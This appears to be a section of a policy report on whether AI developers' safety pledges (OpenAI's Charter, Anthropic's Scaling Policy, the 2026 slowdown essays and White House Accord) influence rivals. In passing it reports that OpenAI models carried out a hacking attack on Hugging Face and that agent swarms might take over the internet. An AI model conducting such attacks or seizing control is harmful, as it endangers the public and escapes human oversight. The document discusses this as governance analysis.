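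### Openness and secrets

Every check described here requires a developer or a government to reveal something it would rather keep private. Anthropic says it does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Another possible reason is that, in the race models, publishing capabilities can push two closely matched developers to cut corners on safety.

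Cotra argues that evaluators should still publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially awkward. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed than its employees do, take part in setting standards. Readers could judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

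It can be hard for a developer to publish evidence about danger while keeping its methods secret. METR found this in November, when it could share its main conclusions about risk but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its competitors move faster. That is reasonable for a company worried about racing, but a pledge to pace development is meant to reassure those same competitors, and they have to trust METR's account of what it saw. METR's judgment is also uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

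The same evaluator could work inside several rival developers and tell each whether the others are keeping their pledges. This is plausible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But an evaluator with deep access to all four would hold secrets from each, so an attacker could steal them all from one place. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

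## How earlier pledges fared

Developers have made public pledges about AI since at least 2018, so outsiders can now compare some of those promises with what the companies did when keeping them became inconvenient.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

The White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the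 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section of the paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but none of the other five companies got full marks, so it cannot be above 21%.)

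A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

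Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they have done to meet each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it. Even full compliance would be weak evidence about racing, because none of the eight commitments requires a company to slow down or hold back a profitable model.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 include a promise to stop, but the deadline for publishing safety frameworks is the easiest part to check. The signatories agreed to publish them by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. About ten of the original sixteen did so, while Mistral AI, Samsung and several others did not. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and released it in August. By March 2026 twelve companies had frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though some were not among the original sixteen.

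In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the transparency promise it made in Seoul, because it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. It had labeled the March version "experimental", and the Seoul text does not specify whether an experimental version counts as a release.

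### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safer project that was close to building AGI. It said it feared a race late in AGI development that left no time for adequate precautions.

OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for its help, but Amodei and his co-founders started that company after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously. He also said he was 70% to 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years.

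Amodei's forecast did not clearly meet the Charter's two-year trigger, and OpenAI could still have rejected his estimate, his definition of success or his company's values. A rival therefore has little reason to expect OpenAI's help. OpenAI can keep its promise indefinitely without changing its behavior, as long as it never decides that another project qualifies.

### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

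In June 2018, Google pledged not to pursue weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The pledge came after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis said there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

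Google's pledge was more specific than OpenAI's and did not depend on what anyone else did, but it bound only Google. OpenAI had already dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, so Google was giving up business that a competitor could take.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and described the safeguards models would need on reaching them. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 that "our commitments have held up pretty well".

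Anthropic had loosened the policy by then, and a year later it removed the promise to pause. The table draws on the history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on Williams and Freund's account.

| Date | What the policy said or changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards fall behind. It might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. |
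| October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one. |
| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the general promise to pause. |
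| April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that models do not cross the threshold for automating AI research if they only keep overall progress from slowing. |

Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. Mowshowitz thinks the requirements changed somewhat "when inconvenient".

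Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish whether the models were dangerous. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

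Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever other developers do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

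Two promises to delay survive, both limited to models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

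Both depend on evidence that Anthropic may not have, as it acknowledges in the policy. Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. So when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which is the usual situation for AI developers, the new policy lets it proceed where the old one required it to hold back.

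Mowshowitz accepts that the old promise was unworkable but argues that Anthropic broke it, and that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and accused a critic of not having read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had only said what the conditions were, not that they would never change. He is right that the text always allowed revisions, but a promise to pause is of little use to a rival if the developer can withdraw it before having to pause.

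### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower on its own scale. In April 2025 it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

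These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's clause of October 2024, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, a careless rival also lowers the standard OpenAI has to meet. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would block 95% of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's would block 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 50% and still be more protective. It would have to argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, which is easier once a dangerous model is already available.

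Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He had noticed that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the exception itself.

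### What the four pledges had in common

| Pledge | Unclear terms | Depends on rivals? | Who can change it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safer project | Which projects have good values, and when one is "close" | Yes | OpenAI | No sign of use |
| Google will not build weapons or abusive surveillance | A technology's main purpose; accepted norms | No | Google | Removed after almost seven years |
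| Anthropic will pause if safeguards fall behind | When a model has crossed a threshold | In an emergency at first, then more broadly | Anthropic | Removed after 29 months |
| OpenAI will release only models it rates safe enough | How to rate the danger; "comparable" safeguards | Since April 2025 | OpenAI | Exception added after 16 months |

Each of these companies could change its promise alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. None of these people represents a competitor or the public. Laws such as SB 53 leave the power to change these promises with the developer. Vagueness does not explain all the outcomes, because Google's promise was fairly clear and Anthropic's was more detailed than most. Not all the promises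 were conditional on rivals from the beginning, either.

Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they withdrew their promises, and OpenAI's exception applies only when a competitor behaves badly. This is how developers would behave in an assurance game. It also fits the simpler explanation that the companies wanted the business and used competition as an acceptable excuse. Their public statements cannot show which explanation is true, because a company would give the same reason in either case.

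### The case for revising a pledge openly

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with Anthropic's rewrite but later viewed it more favorably. They saw three options for the company. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind less careful developers. It could have kept the promise on paper and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. The third option, which they thought best, was to drop the promise and explain why.

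Williams and Freund add that a burdensome promise can distort a company's account of its risks. If a company must pause once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to declare it. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and can admit that a risk is high without having to pause. Such an admission would be useful to rivals and governments, but Williams and Freund concede that it would attract less attention than a pause. It would also leave the dangerous model in use.

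Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that developers know too little to choose binding commitments wisely in advance. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one purpose was to make companies work urgently on reducing risk. The old policy seems to have had this effect at Anthropic, which says it built better filters against biological and chemical weapons to comply with its own rules.

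Public goals may provide some of the same pressure without a threat to stop. Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that was at least as effective as the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. It met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to give up any sales.

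The defense of revising pledges openly is convincing on honesty. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He objects that being right to abandon a promise does not excuse a company for having made it or benefited from it in the meantime. If a company could revise its pledges without consequence whenever they became burdensome, others would have no reason to rely on the next one. Anthropic could have reduced this problem in 2023 by stating prominently that its promise depended on other developers, as AI Lab Watch recommends for steps that are too burdensome to take alone.

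### Whether a revised pledge is worse than none

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, and the developer's pledge doesn't change that estimate because any developer would make one. The developer then revises the pledge. If 20% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would have done so in the circumstances, the rival should lower its estimate to 20%. If conditions had changed so much that 70% of sincere developers would have revised too, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. In both cases, the rival would have trusted the developer more if it had made no pledge.

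A pledge could have a better result if the developer had already made sacrifices to keep it. If those sacrifices had raised the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer was sincere to 60%, a revision that 70% of sincere developers would have made would leave it at about 57%, still higher than before the sacrifices. A developer's explanation matters because it can persuade rivals that a sincere company would have made the same change.

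No study has measured how much rivals trusted a developer before and after it revised a pledge. The available evidence is about imitation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, so competitors pay attention to pledges. They may also copy weaker pledges. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own, although both companies faced the same competition and could have had the idea independently. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports Anthropic had added.

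There is better evidence of lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that after it did, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have since broken with Anthropic, though some object mainly to its use of AI to build better AI. Such critics don't decide how fast competing developers move, but developers recruit from the same community, and its members often know what the companies are doing.

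Amodei answers that people should judge Anthropic by what it has given up. In October 2026 he defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and listed nine decisions that had lost the company business (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). For example, Anthropic had the first of its powerful Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He estimated that the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

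If that estimate is right, Anthropic made a substantial sacrifice in the months after it withdrew its general promise to pause. Mowshowitz puts more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. However, a rival planning its next two years needs to know what Anthropic will do when a delay requires a bigger sacrifice than it did in 2026, and Anthropic's past restraint is only partial evidence of that.

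## The slowdown pledges of 2026 and what rivals did next

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Seven months later its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several competing companies publicly agreed. These events came closer than any earlier episode to testing whether one developer's pledge changes what its rivals do. However, much of what developers said in these months was advice to governments or each other, and only a small part was a promise about their own conduct.

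### A request from employees

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Eventually 1,386 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

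The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, and said competitive pressure kept companies and countries from doing so alone. They made no promises on their employers' behalf. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they also did not ask any company to slow down yet.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in the assurance game, where a developer may race only because it doubts that its rivals would also prefer restraint. The statement gave each company some evidence about what senior people at the others wanted. But signing required little of the signatories, most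 of whom do not decide how fast their companies develop AI.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The July attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

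His plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first by itself.

| Step | Anthropic's promise | What Amodei urged |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | To give them employee-like access | Governments should require other frontier developers to do the same |
| Coordination among democracies | None | Companies should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support |
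| Global coordination | None | Democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance |

The essay became famous as a call to slow down, but Anthropic's one firm promise in it was about verification. Anthropic could have kept that promise while developing AI as fast as before. Amodei thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not commit the company to any particular delay.

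Altman called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk also said AI development needed to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax.

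In his reply, Altman made a promise that outsiders could later compare with OpenAI's conduct. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is a much weaker statement, because a company can sincerely believe it and still wait for others to go first.

The third step soon met resistance. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected these calls in early October, although the White House had recently arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

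### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement he called "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
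2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal duties, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Its third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but a company could satisfy that layer with an auditor who visits once a year.

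The signatories also disagreed about what the Accord meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A rival that signed because it shared Sacks's view would expect to do little more. The Accord is therefore better evidence that the companies accept outside audits than that they intend to slow down.

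### Anthropic's first steps in November

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He described Anthropic's own measures as "first steps" towards following these principles voluntarily. Most of these measures are weaker than the law he proposed.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic is doing |
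|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Publishing risk reports every three to six months |
| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Letting outsiders test its models, without power to block them |
| Embedded evaluators | Hosting a METR team since October |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next | Waiting 14 days, as an experiment |
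| Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety has kept up | Delaying its next model and pausing general releases, for as long as it chooses |

During the 14 days, Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work but not for research into making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90 because it is difficult to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

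The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the figure in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that once AI is improving itself, Claude would reach a dangerous level after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

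The delay to the next model is more substantial. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in November, but postponed it by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work was not ready by January.

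Anthropic also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It said it had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. These moves may be a better signal of intent than the 14-day wait, because they take people away from making models more capable and because competitors who recruit from the same small community are likely to hear about them. However, the company could move these people back, and Amodei calls all the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

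### What rivals had done by December

OpenAI reported a bigger interruption than the one Amodei announced. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second, writing that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". In the essay, they did not name anyone outside OpenAI who had verified their account.

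If OpenAI's rivals learned about the pause only in November, it could not have reassured them in September. The same is true of Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining, which Amodei also revealed on November 30. Each company may have been holding back while believing the other was not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain a safe pace by watching each other, and neither company could respond to restraint it did not know about.

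It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to match the evaluator commitment. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's November essays on pacing don't mention outside checks. OpenAI may still be arranging them, since Anthropic needed about a month to start its first team even though it had already worked with METR for a year. Google, Meta and xAI agreed to outside audits when they signed the Accord, but there appears to be no public sign that any of them has given evaluators employee-like access or delayed a model because of the pledges.

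OpenAI kept launching products. At its developer conference on September 29, the day of the Accord, it presented a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. This is consistent with its account of the pause, since a company can build such products on models it has already trained. But it suggests that OpenAI took "slowing down" to mean training its most advanced models more slowly, not selling less AI.

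OpenAI also began proposing limits for the whole industry. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals developers had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to agree on one. On November 22, Pachocki suggested a possible measure for such an agreement.

### The search for a common limit

Pachocki uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually give the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity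 of 2.1.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to "common limits" that they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI did not promise to stop on its own at any particular loss.

A common limit needs a common scale, which developers do not have. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that they divide text into fragments differently. Anthropic's models use more fragments per word, so each fragment is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, with a total loss of 750. If one divides the page into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,100, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.68. The second model appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, though it predicts the page no better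 than the first.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed that the two scales were not comparable, because each company measures its models on its own code. He also objected that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and that this might be more dangerous. A developer could respect Pachocki's limit and continue to race by improving its models after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of what happened after pretraining.

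The two companies could agree to test their models on the same hidden text and measure the loss per character instead of per fragment. That would fix the problem of scale but wouldn't answer Kaplan's second objection, so a workable limit would also need to cover what finished models can do.

### Two share offerings

In September, OpenAI put off selling shares to the public. Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company without public shareholders may find it easier to delay a profitable model, so the decision is consistent with slowing down. But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Selling roughly 2% of the company would raise that amount, and the postponement didn't prevent OpenAI from spending the money on larger training runs.

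Anthropic completed its record-breaking offering in November. It had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies routinely list every serious risk in offering documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. The offering gave Anthropic more shareholders who expect growth and more money to develop AI, but it also helped the company pay for safety work and survive a delay.

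Neither decision shows whether a company is racing. How each company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety would be much better evidence, but outsiders cannot see this division.

The stock market's reaction to Anthropic's announcement is a little more informative. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on November 30, to $98.85, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before. Nolan linked the rise to the pause. If investors did welcome the pause, a developer might be able to hold back for longer than in the race models, because restraint would not always reduce its value. However, a pause that raises the share price would not work well as a costly signal, since an insincere company would also benefit from pausing. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is too little evidence to settle either point.

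### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that one company can improve how others behave without any agreement between them. In his second essay, he describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push its competitors to adopt it. In his main example, recruitment, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

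The prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of the report shows how this could work. In that game, racing is worth 1 point more than restraint, whatever the rival does. Suppose that when one developer restrains and the other races, recruits and customers worth 1.5 points move from the racer to the restrainer. Racing alone then yields 2.5 instead of 4, and restraining alone yields 2.5 instead of 1. The developer now does better by restraining whether its rival restrains (3 against 2.5) or races (2.5 against 2), as it would with any shift worth more than 1 point.

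A developer adopts the practice to avoid losing people, even if it expects its rivals to cheat, so trust plays no part in the decision. Altman may have been trying to avoid losing researchers to a company that looked more responsible when he quickly promised to match Anthropic's evaluators, so the promise does not show that he trusted Anthropic more than before.

The mechanism probably works better for promises that recruits can check. They can easily find out whether a company hosts outside evaluators, but not whether it waits 14 days before putting a new model to work. Recruits may also want to work on the most capable models, so a developer that fell behind by slowing down could lose some of the people its caution had attracted. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion because it justifies building the technology he considers dangerous.

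Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence over others if it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this its central objection. It argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to run both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the strategy speeds up AI development without making it safe enough. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still exert some of this influence from second place.

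Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but has a smaller worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they do not care about, giving other companies a false idea of what recruits want. That would matter if developers adopted popular practices instead of more useful ones.

Whether Anthropic's strategy is worthwhile depends on how much safer its example makes other companies and how much its competition speeds them up. Nobody has measured either effect. The business Anthropic has given up is evidence that it is sincere, but it could be sincere and still speed up the race.

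### Signs of trust and distrust

Developers have not said how much they trust each other, so outsiders have to infer it from their actions. The most encouraging sign is the exchange of technical information in November and December. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. This looks like reciprocity, and the exchange gave both companies something specific to discuss.

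Pachocki's reason was urgency, not confidence in his competitors. OpenAI may also have wanted to influence which measure the industry adopts, and a company that believes it is ahead has less to fear from disclosing its progress.

Anthropic still seemed wary of its rivals. Less than two months after they endorsed a slowdown in September, it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to avoid helping competitors move faster. It evidently expected at least some of them to use the information to speed up.

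A company can be this cautious and still want a joint slowdown, as the assurance game shows. By December the two companies were more open about their intentions and some of their measurements, but there is little sign that either had taken a serious risk because it trusted the other's word.

### What else changed in those months

Even if OpenAI slowed down after Amodei's essay, the essay may not have been the reason. OpenAI could see his two concerns, faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, just as well as he could, and its own models had carried out the attack. The two companies could have responded to the same events independently.

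OpenAI had already pledged in its safety policy to pause development at a level of risk it defines as "critical" until it has better controls. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached that level, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI might therefore have paused in September because of its own policy. If the pause began before September 12, Amodei's essay cannot have caused it.

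The Trump administration had also put pressure on developers by restricting several advanced models in the two months before the employees' statement. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI, and on the day of the Accord the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Both companies were also deciding when to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to appear careful.

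To estimate the effect of the pledges, researchers would need a comparison case, such as a similar developer that faced the same incidents and political pressure but did not know about the pledges. No such developer exists, because all of them could read Amodei's essay the day he published it. Comparing companies that endorsed the essay with companies that did not would be misleading, since a company that already planned to slow down had more reason to endorse it.

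The same problem applies to disappointing results. Companies order chips and plan training runs many months in advance, but Amodei's two essays were only 11 weeks apart. A rival that changed its plans in September might have shown little sign of it by December. It might also have gone even faster without any pledges.

Evaluators embedded in several developers could eventually provide better evidence. They could record each company's training plans before a rival made a pledge, see whether the plans changed afterward, and ask the people responsible why. Other events might still explain a change, but the evaluators would at least know whether a pause began before or after the pledge that supposedly inspired it.

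## Joint pledges, antitrust law and market power

The company heads who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 spoke separately, and each company remained free to wait for the others. Under a joint pledge, no developer would have to go first, because all of them would start to hold back at the same time and on the same terms. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer could be confident the others would follow.

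However, a joint pledge resembles a cartel. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers do better if both restrain themselves than if both race, just as two shops do better if both keep their prices high than if they undercut each other. Legislators wrote antitrust law to stop companies from making such agreements, because customers pay for them. A pause that prevents a catastrophe would benefit people outside the agreement, but the companies' promises to each other might look much like a cartel's.

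### The Coordinated Pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a detailed design for a joint pledge in September 2023. It has five steps:

1. Evaluation. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. Discovery. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also halts work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
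3. Notice and joint pause. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who take the same steps with their own similar models.
4. Investigation. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Resumption. Work starts again once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

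Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be and how similar two models must be. If all large language models counted as similar, one failed test would stop the whole industry.

Joining the scheme would also expose each developer to the other developers' false alarms. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and the tests wrongly fail a safe model 2% of the time. A developer that paused only for its own results would have about an 8% chance of a needless pause in a year, compared with about 33% under the joint scheme. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but a higher threshold would also miss more real dangers.

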